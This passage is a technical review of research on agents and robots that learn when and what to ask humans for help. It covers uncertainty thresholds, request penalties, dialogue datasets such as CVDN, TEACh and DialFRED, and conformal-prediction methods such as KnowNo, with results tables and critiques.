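Here $\gamma$ is the discount, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action. The published equation omits $r$ from the middle term, apparently by mistake. In use, the agent asks whenever $M - Q^2$ reaches a threshold $\epsilon$.

For example, if the agent has an even chance of earning 10 or nothing, $Q$ is 5, $M$ is 50 and the variance is 25. If it is sure to earn 10, the variance is zero.

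The variance is also zero if the agent is sure to earn nothing. Singi and colleagues argue that help can change little when the agent is certain of the outcome. Their argument makes sense if the agent is sure to succeed, but an agent needs help most when it is sure to fail. A HULA agent that always walked into the same dead end would never ask for help there.

The team tested HULA in three small grid worlds. In two of them, the agent knows its position but the floor is slippery, so it moves in its chosen direction only 45% of the time and otherwise in a random one. The expert's moves always work. One of these worlds contains traps that end the run, and the other offers a risky shortcut. In the third, the agent sees only the 5 by 5 block of squares around it, and some places look identical.

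Singi and colleagues trained agents that could ask for help but received a penalty for each request. They trained a separate agent for each penalty size and did not deduct the penalty from the test scores.

In the world with traps, the two methods earned similar returns for the same number of calls. In the world with the limited view, HULA did better when agents made more than two and up to eight calls, and the two methods did equally well above eight.

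The penalty agents did better than HULA in the shortcut world. They had trained with the expert, so they headed for the shortcut and asked for help when they reached it. HULA had learned its route without the expert and took the longer route. An agent trained without a helper can learn where it is uncertain, but not which routes become worth taking once help is available.

However, no penalty the team tried produced an agent that completed the shortcut world with two calls. They suspect that a high penalty distorted the rewards so much that the agent couldn't learn the task. But if two calls are not enough to get through the shortcut safely, there may also be no penalty that makes two the best number of calls, as in the invented example above. HULA could reach such budgets because $\epsilon$ adjusts the number of calls without changing the policy that moves the agent.

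HULA's uncertainty estimates were not always reliable. In the trap world, four of the five squares it rated most uncertain were among the true top five, as measured by repeated simulated runs. In the shortcut world, only one of the five was, although six of its top ten were among the true top ten. If HULA could make only a few calls in the shortcut world, it would often have made them in the wrong places.

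HULA's clearest advantage is that it needed no expert calls in training. Each penalty agent in the two slippery worlds needed about 70,000. If a person took five seconds over each call, that would take about 97 hours, and using a different penalty would require training another agent for another 97 hours.

### One policy for many prices

Singh and colleagues avoided training a new agent for each cost per request. In their method, Ask4Help, a small network decides when an expert should take over from an existing agent. They wanted users to be able to adjust how often this happens, since someone who doesn't mind requests during the day might find them very disruptive at other times.

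They fixed the penalty for asking for help and varied the penalty for failure. This has much the same effect as varying the penalty for asking, because only the ratio between the two matters. In the object-finding task, the failure penalty ranges from 1 to 30, the first request carries a penalty of 1, and each step the expert takes adds 0.01. At the start of each training run, the program picks one of 30 failure penalties at random and gives the network a code for it. After training, the user can make the network ask more or less often by choosing a different code, without retraining it.

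The improvement a request needs to break even varies widely with the penalty for failure. When the penalty is 30, the first request has to raise the chance of success by just over 3 percentage points. When it is 10, the request has to add 10 points. When it is 1, the request would have to turn certain failure into certain success, so a well-trained network should never ask.

Ask4Help penalises the first request heavily because it interrupts someone, and penalises the steps that follow only lightly because that person is already engaged. In ESearch-R1, Zhou and colleagues assumed the opposite, with each question penalised more than the last. Both schemes are plausible for different kinds of help, but Ask4Help's favours one long intervention, while ESearch-R1's favours one or two well-chosen questions.

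Singh and colleagues obtained a range of results from a single network by changing the code. Success rose by 16 percentage points when the expert took 4% of the steps, and it passed 92% when the expert took 17%. An agent that handed over control at random steps needed the expert for 41% of steps to pass 90% success. Training the request network on six scenes instead of fifteen lowered success by only 2 percentage points.

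The agent was not penalized for taking longer, so it had good reason to search everywhere before asking for help, as Singh and colleagues say a good policy should. This made its paths long, and SPL rose only from about 0.25 to 0.33, much less than success did. Someone waiting for the object might have preferred that the agent ask earlier.

They also tried a hard cap on expert help. Without a cap, one version of the policy succeeded in 86.3% of tasks, with the expert taking an average of 17 steps per task. When the team limited the expert to 20 steps in every task, in both training and testing, success fell to 70%, even though the limit was above the previous average. Some tasks probably needed far more than 20 steps of help and many needed little or none, and a cap per task, unlike an average budget, doesn't let the agent carry unused steps over to other tasks. Part of the drop could also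 come from training a new policy. Under the same cap, the confidence gap from *Just Ask* reached 61% success, so learning when to ask was still an advantage.

In a second task, putting a room's objects back in place, the existing agent failed about 93% of the time, and a penalty for failure at the end gave the network too little to learn from. Singh and colleagues replaced the penalty with a reward for progress in tidying the room. Success then rose from 6.9% to 90.4%, but the expert took 39% of the steps. Using the confidence gap to decide when to ask for help achieved nearly the same result, with the expert taking 63% of the steps.

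### Choosing a cap or a price

A fixed request budget suits a helper with limited time. If one operator can answer 200 requests per shift and looks after 20 robots, each robot can have a budget of ten, and the operator will never receive more than 200. A penalty per request doesn't guarantee a limit, because the number of requests depends on how well the robot performs without help. When Singh and colleagues replaced their navigation agent with one that moved at random and kept the same penalties, the expert took 99% of the steps.

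The cap on requests should cover the period over which the helper's time is scarce. For the operator, that period is the shift, so a limit on each task would waste requests on easy tasks and withhold them from hard ones. The language-model agent Ask-to-Act has limits on its questions, while PACT combines a cost per request with a daily cap.

A cost per request makes more sense than a fixed budget when interruptions and failures can be measured in the same units. A warehouse may know that an operator's answer costs 50 cents and a failed delivery costs 10 dollars, so a robot should ask whenever an answer would raise its chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. If a parcel is worth more, the designer can raise its cost of failure and the robot will ask more readily, whereas a fixed budget would allow the same number of requests for every parcel. Few households could put figures on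 interruptions or failures, but they could still use a control like the one in Ask4Help, turning it down when the robot interrupts too often and up when it fails too often.

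## Learning what to ask from human dialogues

Thresholds, budgets and penalties for asking determine when an agent asks for help. Agents in VNLA, HANNA and *Just Ask* only had to decide when to ask, because a request was just a signal that they wanted help. An agent that can ask where the mugs are, or whether to take the left-hand door, also has to pick the right question. Rewards can teach this, as they did for the agent that chose between three kinds of request. Other researchers recorded two people doing the task together, one who moved and one who knew more, and trained agents on their written messages.

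### A navigator and a guide

*Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (Thomason, Murray and colleagues, 2019) presents Cooperative Vision-and-Dialog Navigation (CVDN), a dataset of 2,050 conversations recorded in 83 of the Matterport3D buildings. In each conversation, two online workers, a navigator and a guide, received a hint such as "The goal room contains a plant", in a building where several rooms had one. The navigator could walk, type a question or guess that they had arrived. After a wrong guess, they had to ask a question before moving again. The guide saw everything the navigator saw. After each question, the guide also watched an animation of the next five steps on the shortest route, then answered in their own words.

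The average conversation had 82 words and about three questions with answers. Navigators took 25 steps where the shortest route took 17. In about 5% of conversations, they asked nothing and found the right room by luck.

The team labelled 100 of the conversations by hand and classed 23% of the navigators' messages as vacuous, such as "Ok, now where?" The guide could see the navigator's position and the next five steps, so the navigator didn't need to write anything more specific.

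Thomason and colleagues cut the conversations into 7,415 tasks. In each task, the agent reads what the two people have written so far and has to move closer to the goal room. It did not learn to ask questions itself. Its score is how many metres closer it gets. The table gives results for unseen test buildings.

| What the agent read | Metres closer to the goal |
|---|---|
| Name of the object only | 1.90 |
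| Also the guide's last answer | 2.05 |
| Also the question before it | 2.27 |
| Also all earlier questions and answers | 2.35 |
| Human navigators, for comparison | 8.48 |

Only the agent given the whole conversation did significantly better than the one given just the object's name, and the difference was 45 centimetres.

The choice of route to imitate made a larger difference. Agents that trained on the five steps the guide had seen got 1.25 metres closer, and those that trained on the navigators' own routes got 2.11 metres closer. Navigators often used what they knew about houses to continue past the part the guide had described, but they also made mistakes. The agents in the table trained on the navigator's route if it passed through the end of the guide's five steps, and on the five steps otherwise.

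### A commander and a follower

*TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) recorded pairs of people, a commander and a follower, doing household tasks in AI2-THOR. The commander knew the task and its remaining steps, could look up where objects were, and saw a map and both players' views. The follower did not know the task at the start but was the only one who could handle objects. Either could send a message at any time. In an example from *Don't Copy the Teacher* (2022), the commander asks for coffee in a clean mug and says the mugs are in the microwave. The follower asks how many to make, and the commander says one is enough.

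The dataset has 3,047 sessions covering 12 kinds of task, from watering a plant to preparing breakfast. The workers completed about 74% of the 4,365 sessions they started, and collecting them all cost $105,000. A successful session averaged about 14 messages and 132 actions by the follower.

Padmakumar and colleagues built three tests from these sessions:

- **Execution from dialogue history:** the agent receives the conversation and actions up to some point and has to produce the changes that the follower made before the next message.
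- **Trajectory from dialogue:** the agent reads the entire conversation in advance and then does the whole task.
- **Two-agent task completion:** programs play both roles and have to communicate.

Only the last test gives an agent any reason to ask a question, because in the other two the agent reads the answers to questions a person already asked.

The first results were poor. In unseen test rooms, no version of the team's model completed more than 6% of the segments in the first test, and a version that could not read the conversation completed 4.2%. In the second test, the model completed 0.17% of tasks. For the two-agent test, the team spent about 150 hours writing rules for a commander and a follower. The pair completed 24.4% of tasks, including more than half of the coffee tasks but none of the breakfast tasks. The commander sent the follower the names of actions and the exact screen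 positions to click, so the follower had little left to ask about.

### Choosing from a menu of questions

DialFRED trains an agent to choose its questions. Gao and colleagues collected 53,000 questions and answers for it for about $10,000, without pairing workers. Each worker watched a ten-second clip of the situation before a task and read an instruction such as "Open the microwave." The worker then picked a helpful question from a menu or typed a new one, watched a second clip of an expert doing the task, and answered their own question.

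The agent has two parts, a questioner and a performer that carries out the task. The questioner chooses a question type (location, appearance or direction) and an object, or asks nothing. During tasks, a program uses the simulator's data to answer with sentences such as "The fork is behind you on the countertop." The questioner first learned to predict the workers' choices, then trained with the rewards and penalties described in the section on budgets.

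Asking fewer, well-chosen questions worked about as well as asking every applicable one. The performer succeeded in 32.0% of tasks in unseen rooms when it received the answers to all applicable questions at the start, an average of 3.24 per task. It succeeded in 32.7% with a trained questioner that could ask only at the start and averaged 0.37 questions per task.

Both results are far above the 18.3% for the agent that never asked, but some of that gain may have come from differences in training. The performers that could receive answers had trained on instructions with answers attached, while the one that never asked had trained on instructions alone. The published comparisons also do not include a questioner trained only by imitating the workers or one trained only with rewards, so it is unclear how much the human questions contributed.

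### Trying out a question before asking it

Roman Roman, Bisk and colleagues used the CVDN conversations to train an agent that writes its own questions, in *RMM* (2020), short for recursive mental model. One network moves, another writes questions and a third plays the guide, which sees the next five steps of the shortest route as the human guides did. The agent asks after every four moves, close to the human average of 4.5, so it does not learn when to ask. It chooses what to ask by trying out the consequences:

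1. The question network writes several candidates, three in the main version.
2. The guide network answers them.
3. The navigation network works out the five moves it would make after each answer.
4. The agent keeps the question and answer that lead to the best moves, and continues from there.

During training, the best moves are those that bring the agent closest to the goal, and this progress also serves as a reward for all three networks. During testing, the agent has no access to its distance from the goal, so it keeps the moves its policy assigns the highest probability.

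This procedure would be hard to use with a person. The agent chooses its question by comparing several trial answers from a network that sees the correct route, and a human guide would have to answer every trial question. If the agent imagined the answers itself, it would have to do so without knowing the route. A related weakness, acknowledged in the paper, is that the agent models its partner as a copy of itself.

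The table shows how many metres closer to the goal the agents got over a whole task. The basic agent uses similar networks but does not try out its questions.

| | Seen, no conversation | Seen, with conversation | Unseen, no conversation | Unseen, with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 20.1 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| RMM, three candidates | 18.9 | 14.0 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Shortest route | 32.8 | 32.8 | 29.3 | 29.3 |

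With conversation in unseen buildings, the RMM agent got a metre closer to the goal than the basic agent. But both agents got closer when they had only the object's name and no conversation. For seen buildings, *RMM* suggests that the agents had learned how to search rather than how to use dialogue, and the results in unseen buildings look much the same.

RMM's questions were more varied than those of a basic agent trained on extra conversations that the networks had generated. RMM used over 500 different words, while people used nearly 900 and the basic agent used 22 and tended to repeat "should i go into the room?" But some of RMM's output was ungrammatical, such as "lots of sink in this house, or wrong did". People usually reached the goal within three or four questions, while RMM made progress for the first 10 to 15 questions and then stalled less than a quarter of the way there.

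### Deciding when and what to ask

*ELBA* decides both when to ask and what to ask, using segments of TEACh sessions. When the agent's uncertainty passes a threshold, a planning network predicts the remaining steps, such as finding a potato and picking it up. These steps and the nouns in them become candidate answers, and another network writes a question to fit each one. The agent adds template questions about an object's location or appearance, the direction to turn, and the current or next step. A scoring network, trained partly on exchanges from TEACh, ranks the question-answer pairs by how well they suit the situation. The agent picks one of the best pairs and uses it only if reading it reduces the agent's uncertainty.

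The agent's own planning network generates the answers to its free-form questions, so asking them is not really requesting outside help. The template answers about objects do use the simulator's data.

The table compares ELBA's entropy version with the same kind of agent that asks no questions. Goal conditions are the separate changes a task requires, such as moving a potato into the pot.

| | No questions | ELBA |
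|---|---|---|
| Success, seen rooms | 15.1% | 15.8% |
| Success, unseen rooms | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Goal conditions met, seen rooms | 15.7% | 19.2% |
| Goal conditions met, unseen rooms | 3.3% | 3.8% |

These gains are small for the number of questions asked. ELBA asked an average of 44 questions per task when it used only templates. A version that asked every three steps asked 102 and did slightly better in seen rooms. By comparison, TEACh's human followers wrote about five messages in a whole session, and ELBA's tasks are only parts of sessions.

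Many of the questions also came at the wrong time. In one run, the agent asked about the colour of the cabinet where it would later put a salt shaker before it had found the salt shaker. In a small user study, participants judged 81% of the exchanges relevant to the task but only 61% relevant to the step at which they occurred. The same paper reports a somewhat larger gain for HELPER, an agent built on a large language model that asked about errors as they occurred, with its success rate rising from 9.5% to 11.1%.

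### Guides who cannot see the agent

Han and colleagues argue that an all-knowing guide gives people no reason to write good questions, since even "help" gets a perfect answer, so the guide in DialNav cannot see the navigator. In the 2,231 conversations the team recorded, the guide had to guess the navigator's position from a description, and only then saw the shortest route from the guessed position.

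This changed what people wrote. In 97% of a labelled sample, the navigator's first message described the surroundings, such as a living room with two beige armchairs next to a kitchen. Questions averaged 28 words, compared with roughly 11 in CVDN.

Networks trained on these conversations had trouble doing the same. The figures are success rates in percent.

| | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
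|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| With conversation | 27.0 | 13.9 |
| With conversation, guide told the agent's location | 31.4 | 19.8 |

In unseen buildings, the agent did slightly better without the guide. The guide network's estimate of the agent's location was off by about 22 metres on average, while the shortest routes averaged 31 metres, so its directions often started from the wrong place. Han and colleagues suspect they had too few conversations for such a complex task.

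These conversations cost about $7,500, so collecting more would have been expensive. In their 2026 follow-up, Han and colleagues generated more automatically. They joined routes from existing instruction datasets, used descriptions of the scenery as questions, and had a language model rewrite the result as dialogue. Together with the changes to training described earlier, this roughly doubled success in both seen and unseen buildings.

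Other recent systems do not use recorded conversations. In *VLNVerse* (2025), an agent with no training for the task succeeded 42.2% of the time alone and 67.0% when it could ask a language model questions. The small model in *ZeroHero* (2026) learns text-based household tasks by imitating a larger language model that asks for missing details. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) describes an agent that uses rewards to learn which questions to ask.

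TEACh is still used, mostly to test how well agents follow conversations. *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (2025) and *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026) evaluate agents on it. *AmbiK* (2025) describes the labels in TEACh and DialFRED as insufficient for studying whether an agent notices an unclear instruction.

### Should an agent ask what people ask?

Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, whose agent chose between three kinds of request, object to training agents on human questions because people ask about what they themselves don't know. People rarely ask "what objects are next to me?", for example, but a robot with poor vision may need the answer.

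Their experiments support this to a degree, since descriptions of the agent's surroundings helped it greatly in familiar buildings. However, the team had deliberately removed details from what the agent could perceive, so the result is weaker evidence that descriptions would help robots that see well.

DialFRED provides separate evidence because its questioner learned first from human choices and then from rewards. The table shows the share of questions of each type.

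| | Location | Appearance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Questioner after practice with rewards | 65% | 14% | 21% |
| The same, with half of location answers withheld | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| The same, with half of direction answers withheld | 51% | 45% | 4% |

Gao and colleagues describe the trained questioner's mix of questions as similar to the human one, and location questions dominate both. But the share of direction questions more than tripled. A worker who has just watched a clip of the room seldom needs to ask which way to turn, but the answer was evidently useful to the agent. When the program stopped answering some questions, the mix changed again, and success fell by less than two percentage points in each case. An agent that only copied people would not have learned to adjust its questions this way.

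It is also unclear whose questions the agent should copy. Two workers looking at the same DialFRED task agreed on the question only slightly more often than chance (a score of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The usual argument for human-like questions is that people find them easier to answer. In their survey, Gu and colleagues call natural language a "human-friendly" way to ask for help. Their example is a robot that asks whether someone wants the banana in the refrigerator or the apple on the table, a question anyone can answer without learning how the robot works. *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (2026) reports that people took between 4 and 15 seconds to answer questions written by the language model Gemini 3 Flash, and that the model did about as well with their help as with a simulated helper.

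That is a good argument for ordinary wording, but the objection is about which questions to ask. "What objects are next to me?" is clear English, and a person who can see the robot's camera view could answer it, although listing twenty objects would be tedious. An agent can therefore learn from people how to phrase questions, and learn which ones to ask from how they affect its own success. DialFRED's training does something close to this, except that the agent picks questions from a menu instead of wording them freely.

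Fluent wording alone did little to help DialNav's agents navigate. When Han and colleagues replaced the question network with a general vision-language model, the fluency score rose from 4.7 to 9.0 out of 10, but success in seen buildings rose only from 27.0% to 27.3%. More fluent answers lowered success to 22.2%, because the model that wrote them had not been trained to give directions. The guide and the fluency judge were both programs, so the experiment could not measure how much easier the more fluent questions would have been for a person.

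## Asking when several candidate actions remain plausible

A robot that plans with a language model can take its question from the actions it is deciding between, which avoids the expense of recording thousands of conversations to teach it what to ask. If more than one action seems plausible, the robot asks the person to choose. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system called KnowNo based on this idea. The user sets a target success rate, and KnowNo calculates how plausible an action must be to remain a candidate if the robot is to reach that rate with help.

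### Two bowls and a microwave

In the team's main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. KnowNo proceeds as follows:

1. A language model reads a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four different next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal one in. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
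2. The program presents the list to the model as a multiple-choice question and asks for a single letter. The probability the model gives to each letter is that option's score.
3. The program removes every option that scores below a cut-off. The remaining options are the prediction set.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose, in this case between the two bowls.

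If the right action is missing from the set, the person stops the robot.

The multiple-choice format avoids a bias against longer options that comes from scoring whole sentences. A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so longer options tend to score lower. Ren and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls. Scoring sentences instead of letters raised the share of tasks in which the arm asked for help from 79% to 100% when instructions were vague about numbers, which is where the options varied most in length. The share rose from 18% to 32% when instructions used unusual names for objects, where the options varied least.

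### Setting the cut-off by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to turn a model's scores into sets of possible answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. The rate holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores produce larger sets.

The designer first collects $N$ calibration examples, each with a situation $x_i$ and its correct option $y_i$. For each one, the program computes a nonconformity score,

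$$\kappa_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

where $f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the score the model gave the correct option. The result is small when the model strongly favoured the right answer. If the designer accepts an error rate of $\epsilon$, the program sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

This number is called $\hat{q}$, and the program keeps every option that scores at least $1-\hat{q}$.

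With 19 examples and an accepted error of 20%, $k$ is 20 × 0.8, or 16. Suppose the sorted nonconformity scores are these invented ones:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.40, 0.48, 0.56, **0.65**, 0.74, 0.83, 0.95

The sixteenth is 0.65, so the cut-off is 0.35. The table applies it to two instructions, again with invented scores.

| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
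|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| What the robot does | Asks which bowl | Acts |

If the new task comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its nonconformity score is equally likely to land in any of 20 positions when sorted with theirs. It has a 16 in 20 chance, or 80%, of landing in the lowest 16, where it is no larger than the sixteenth-lowest example score, 0.65. The correct option then scores at least 0.35 and stays in the set.

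This 80% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With only 19 examples, a set may happen to be unusually easy, and the true rate typically differs from 80% by about 9 percentage points. With 400 examples, the typical difference is about 2 points. Ren and colleagues used 400 and also made the calibration slightly stricter, so that the target would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for sequences of decisions.

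Unlike the raw threshold in *Just Ask*, this cut-off is based on a chosen error rate, but the robot can still make confident mistakes. If the model gives the metal bowl a score of 0.90, the robot will microwave it without asking. The guarantee allows such errors in up to 20% of tasks, and a ruined microwave counts the same as a misplaced apple.

### Plans with several steps

A robot that sorts three objects makes several decisions, and calibrating each one separately would not give the promised success rate for the whole task. If the set contains the correct action 80% of the time at each of five independent steps, it contains the correct action at all five only 33% of the time. The robot's actual steps are not independent, because each action changes what the robot faces next.

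Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole sequence as one calibration example. Its score is the lowest that the model gave to any correct action along the way:

$$f(\bar{x})_{\bar{y}} = \min_t f(x^t)_{y^t}$$

If the correct actions in a three-step task score 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, the sequence gets the lowest score, 0.40. The rest of the calibration is unchanged. When the lowest score passes the cut-off, all the others do too, so the robot can apply the same cut-off at each step without knowing what comes later.

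In the calibration sequences, every earlier action was correct. This also holds during a real task as long as each set contains the correct action, because the robot then either takes that action or learns it from the person.

The drawback is that one difficult step determines the score of the whole sequence. This lowers the cut-off, so the robot keeps more options even at easy steps.

*ENCP* measured the trade-off between including the correct move in a set of candidates and keeping that set small. It calibrated existing navigation agents on routes in seen buildings and tested them in unseen ones. For one agent, DUET, the target was to include the correct move 90% of the time. When each step counted as a separate calibration example, the sets contained the correct move 85.4% of the time and averaged 2.6 moves. When each route instead contributed only its worst-step score, adjusted for the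 agent's confidence, the sets contained the correct move 96.5% of the time but averaged 6.7 moves.

An agent that asks whenever more than one move remains plausible will ask often if its sets of plausible moves are large. DUET succeeded on 71.2% of routes alone and 98.8% with this rule, but it apparently asked for help on 68.7% of steps. When it asked only if more than eight moves remained, its success rate was 91.1% and its ask rate was 32.3%. The helper was a simulator that always supplied the correct move. The limit of eight was one of several tried on the test routes themselves, so it may not work as well elsewhere.

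### Sorting food and tidying a kitchen

Ren and colleagues tried the multi-step version on a real robot arm that sorted toy food onto two plates, one for items a simulated person liked and one for items the person disliked. Each trial had three items, and the target success rate was 75%. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of score until their total score passes a threshold. They set this threshold so that both methods would plan equally well in simulation, then ran each for 50 trials.

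| | KnowNo | Simple Set | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Task success | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Average options in the set | 1.72 | 2.04 | |
| Steps with a request | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Trials with a request | 92% | 100% | 0% |

KnowNo came close to its target and nearly doubled the success rate, but the robot completed very few trials without asking for help. The task explains much of this need for help. The instructions gave the person's opinion of only ten of the 28 toys, so if a trial's three items were picked at random, the instructions would cover all three only about 4% of the time. In the other trials, the robot had to ask or guess, perhaps from the pattern that the person mostly preferred healthy food.

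The second real robot moved around an office kitchen and made one decision per task, such as which drawer to put a can in or which bin an item belonged in. Its target was 85%. With KnowNo, it chose a correct plan in 87% of tasks, completed 76% and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it chose a correct plan in 62% and completed 51%. With Simple Set, it also chose a correct plan in 87% of tasks but asked for help in 81%.

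These tests used Google's PaLM 2 language model. The team also ran the kitchen tasks, without the robot, on the weaker GPT-3.5, which tended to pick the letters D and E whatever the options were. It still reached 87% correct plans, but it asked in 86% of tasks because conformal prediction compensated for its poor scores by making it ask more. This makes the method reliable, but reaching the target is weak evidence of a robot's capability, because a useless planner can reach it by asking every time.

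### What the guarantee depends on

The kitchen robot planned well enough to meet its 85% target but completed only 76% of tasks, because its movements succeeded about 86% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes the robot can carry it out.

The method also assumes that the text description of the scene is correct. In the sorting experiment, the object detector confused dark toys such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so Ren and colleagues kept them out of the same trial. That is sensible in an experiment about planning, but a household robot won't have that safeguard. If the robot misidentifies the metal bowl as plastic, the language model may be confident because of that error, and the cut-off will not catch it unless the calibration examples included similar errors.

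The person must also always answer correctly, which the team assumed in its experiments.

Finally, new tasks must resemble the calibration tasks. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) tested KnowNo on 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions. The target was for the prediction set to contain the intended action in 85% of scenes. It did so in 80% with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4. With only 100 scenes, the GPT-3.5 shortfall could be due to chance.

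*ENCP* provides stronger evidence. When its calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes on which every set contained the correct move was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. When the agents moved from seen to unseen buildings, that share fell below the target in five of six combinations of agent and dataset. The share of individual steps on which the set contained the correct move still met the target, but missing a single turn can be enough to get an agent lost.

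Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration examples with the person it will serve, in that person's home. These examples would be more relevant, but labelling 400 of them at the team's speed would take someone an hour and a half to four hours.

### Smaller sets and fewer interruptions

KnowNo is designed to minimize the average number of options while still meeting the target, but it achieves this only if the model's scores match the true probabilities. This average does not determine how often a robot asks for help, because it asks whenever more than one option remains. Suppose one robot has 1, 1, 1 and 5 options in four tasks, and another has 2 options in each. Both average two options per task, but the first robot asks once and the second asks four times.

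In the kitchen tests, a version of PaLM 2 with extra training to follow instructions reduced the average set from 2.22 options to 1.86, mainly because fewer sets had three or four options. It still asked for help in 67% of tasks, the same rate as the original. Choosing among two options may be a little easier than choosing among four, but either question interrupts the person.

*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds sets designed to contain only one option as often as possible. In its classification tests, this often reduced the share of sets with more than one option substantially, for example by 20%, while making the average set only slightly larger.

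Another approach is to train the language model with the cut-off in mind. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, did this with a small model, Gemma3-1B, which directed an agent around a grid to fetch and place objects. For each training example, they minimised

$$-\log p_y + \lambda\,\psi(p_y)\,\max(0,\; p_{\text{rival}} - \delta)$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct action, $p_{\text{rival}}$ is that of the most probable wrong action, $\delta$ is the cut-off and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The factor $\psi$ is near 1 when $p_y$ is well above the cut-off and near 0 when it is well below. The model therefore learns to find the correct action first, and then the second term lowers the probability of any wrong action below the cut-off. Because the cut-off depends on the model, the program recalculates it regularly during training.

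Before training, the model kept all six possible actions at every step, so it always asked. Training without the second term reduced requests to 12.7% of steps, and adding the term reduced them to 9.7%. Adding it also raised the share of missions completed without any request from 41.2% to 49.8%. The average set size hardly changed, from 1.138 actions to 1.109, so it is again a poor guide to how often the model asks.

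The team then tested the models, without recalibrating them, in a new grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Help requests made up 11.7% of steps with ordinary training and 6.0% with the extra term, and both models stayed above the 95% success target. But the new grid was smaller, and even the ordinary model completed more missions without help there than in the original grid (58.9% against 41.2%). The missions may therefore have been easier, so this is weak evidence that the guarantee holds in harder surroundings.

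### Questions the robot could have answered itself

It is debatable whether the robot should ask about the two bowls. Metal does not belong in a microwave, so the robot could choose the plastic bowl without asking. Liang and colleagues class instructions like this as clear once safety is considered, and count a request for help as over-asking.

Their method, introspective planning, gives the language model examples of how to reason about such cases. It works in two stages:

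- **Before use:** people mark the valid options in 400 tasks, and the model writes an explanation of why those options are valid.
- **During a task:** the program finds the three most similar instructions and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new task before judging its options.

The model can then list the valid options directly, or the program can apply a conformal cut-off to the model's scores. The table compares both versions with KnowNo and with a simple prompt to list the valid options. The test used GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks, many involving safety. A method succeeded on a task if its set contained the action the person intended, and the methods with a cut-off had a target success rate of 85%.

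| | KnowNo | Simple prompt | Introspective, cut-off | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84.5% | 82.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Requests, all tasks | 77.5% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Requests, clear tasks | 51.3% | 3.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong when it did not ask | 35.3% | 36.2% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Set matched the valid options exactly | 37.5% | 73.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

KnowNo asked for help in half of the clear tasks, yet it was wrong more than a third of the time when it acted alone. It therefore met its target without being good at telling clear instructions from unclear ones. Its questions were often poor as well. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a robot told to bring a soda offers a choice of Coke, Sprite and an apple. In a separate test with only safety-critical tasks, KnowNo's sets of options included an unsafe one 64% of the time, compared with 6% for direct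 introspective planning. A person who answers without thinking could then approve an unsafe action.

The direct version did better than the cut-off version on every measure except the total number of requests. Part of the difference in success is expected, because the cut-off version was calibrated to 85%, below the 96.5% that the direct version reached. But the cut-off version also asked more often in clear tasks and matched the valid options less often. Reducing the model's reasoning to the probabilities of five letters and a single threshold appears to lose useful information.

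The case for keeping the cut-off is stronger with a weaker model. On the same tasks with GPT-3.5, the simple prompt succeeded in 69.5% of cases and a more elaborate prompting method in only 44.0%. KnowNo stayed at 84.5%, although it asked in 94% of tasks. Direct introspective planning still reached 91.0%, but the method would have given users no warning if it had done as badly as the other prompts. Calibration is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know how good their model is, though that person may have to answer a great many questions.

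Unclear instructions also complicate calibration. If someone asks for "that soda" when there are two, both readings are valid, but the calibration example names only the can the person meant. Liang and colleagues tried calibrating on the full set of valid options instead. This fits the problem better, but the resulting sets were too large to be useful.

### Several robots at once

KnowNo could direct a team by treating it as one robot that takes several actions at once, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has 28 possible actions, two robots have 784 joint actions and 15 have about $5 \times 10^{21}$. A question about a joint action also doesn't show the person which robot's action is uncertain.

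*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) avoids this by letting the robots choose in turn. In its system, S-ATLAS, each robot sees what the others have already chosen, scores its own 28 actions and has its own prediction set, so fifteen robots need 420 scores per round. The calibration works as it does in KnowNo, except that a sequence includes every robot's decision in every round, and the sequence's score is the lowest score among those decisions.

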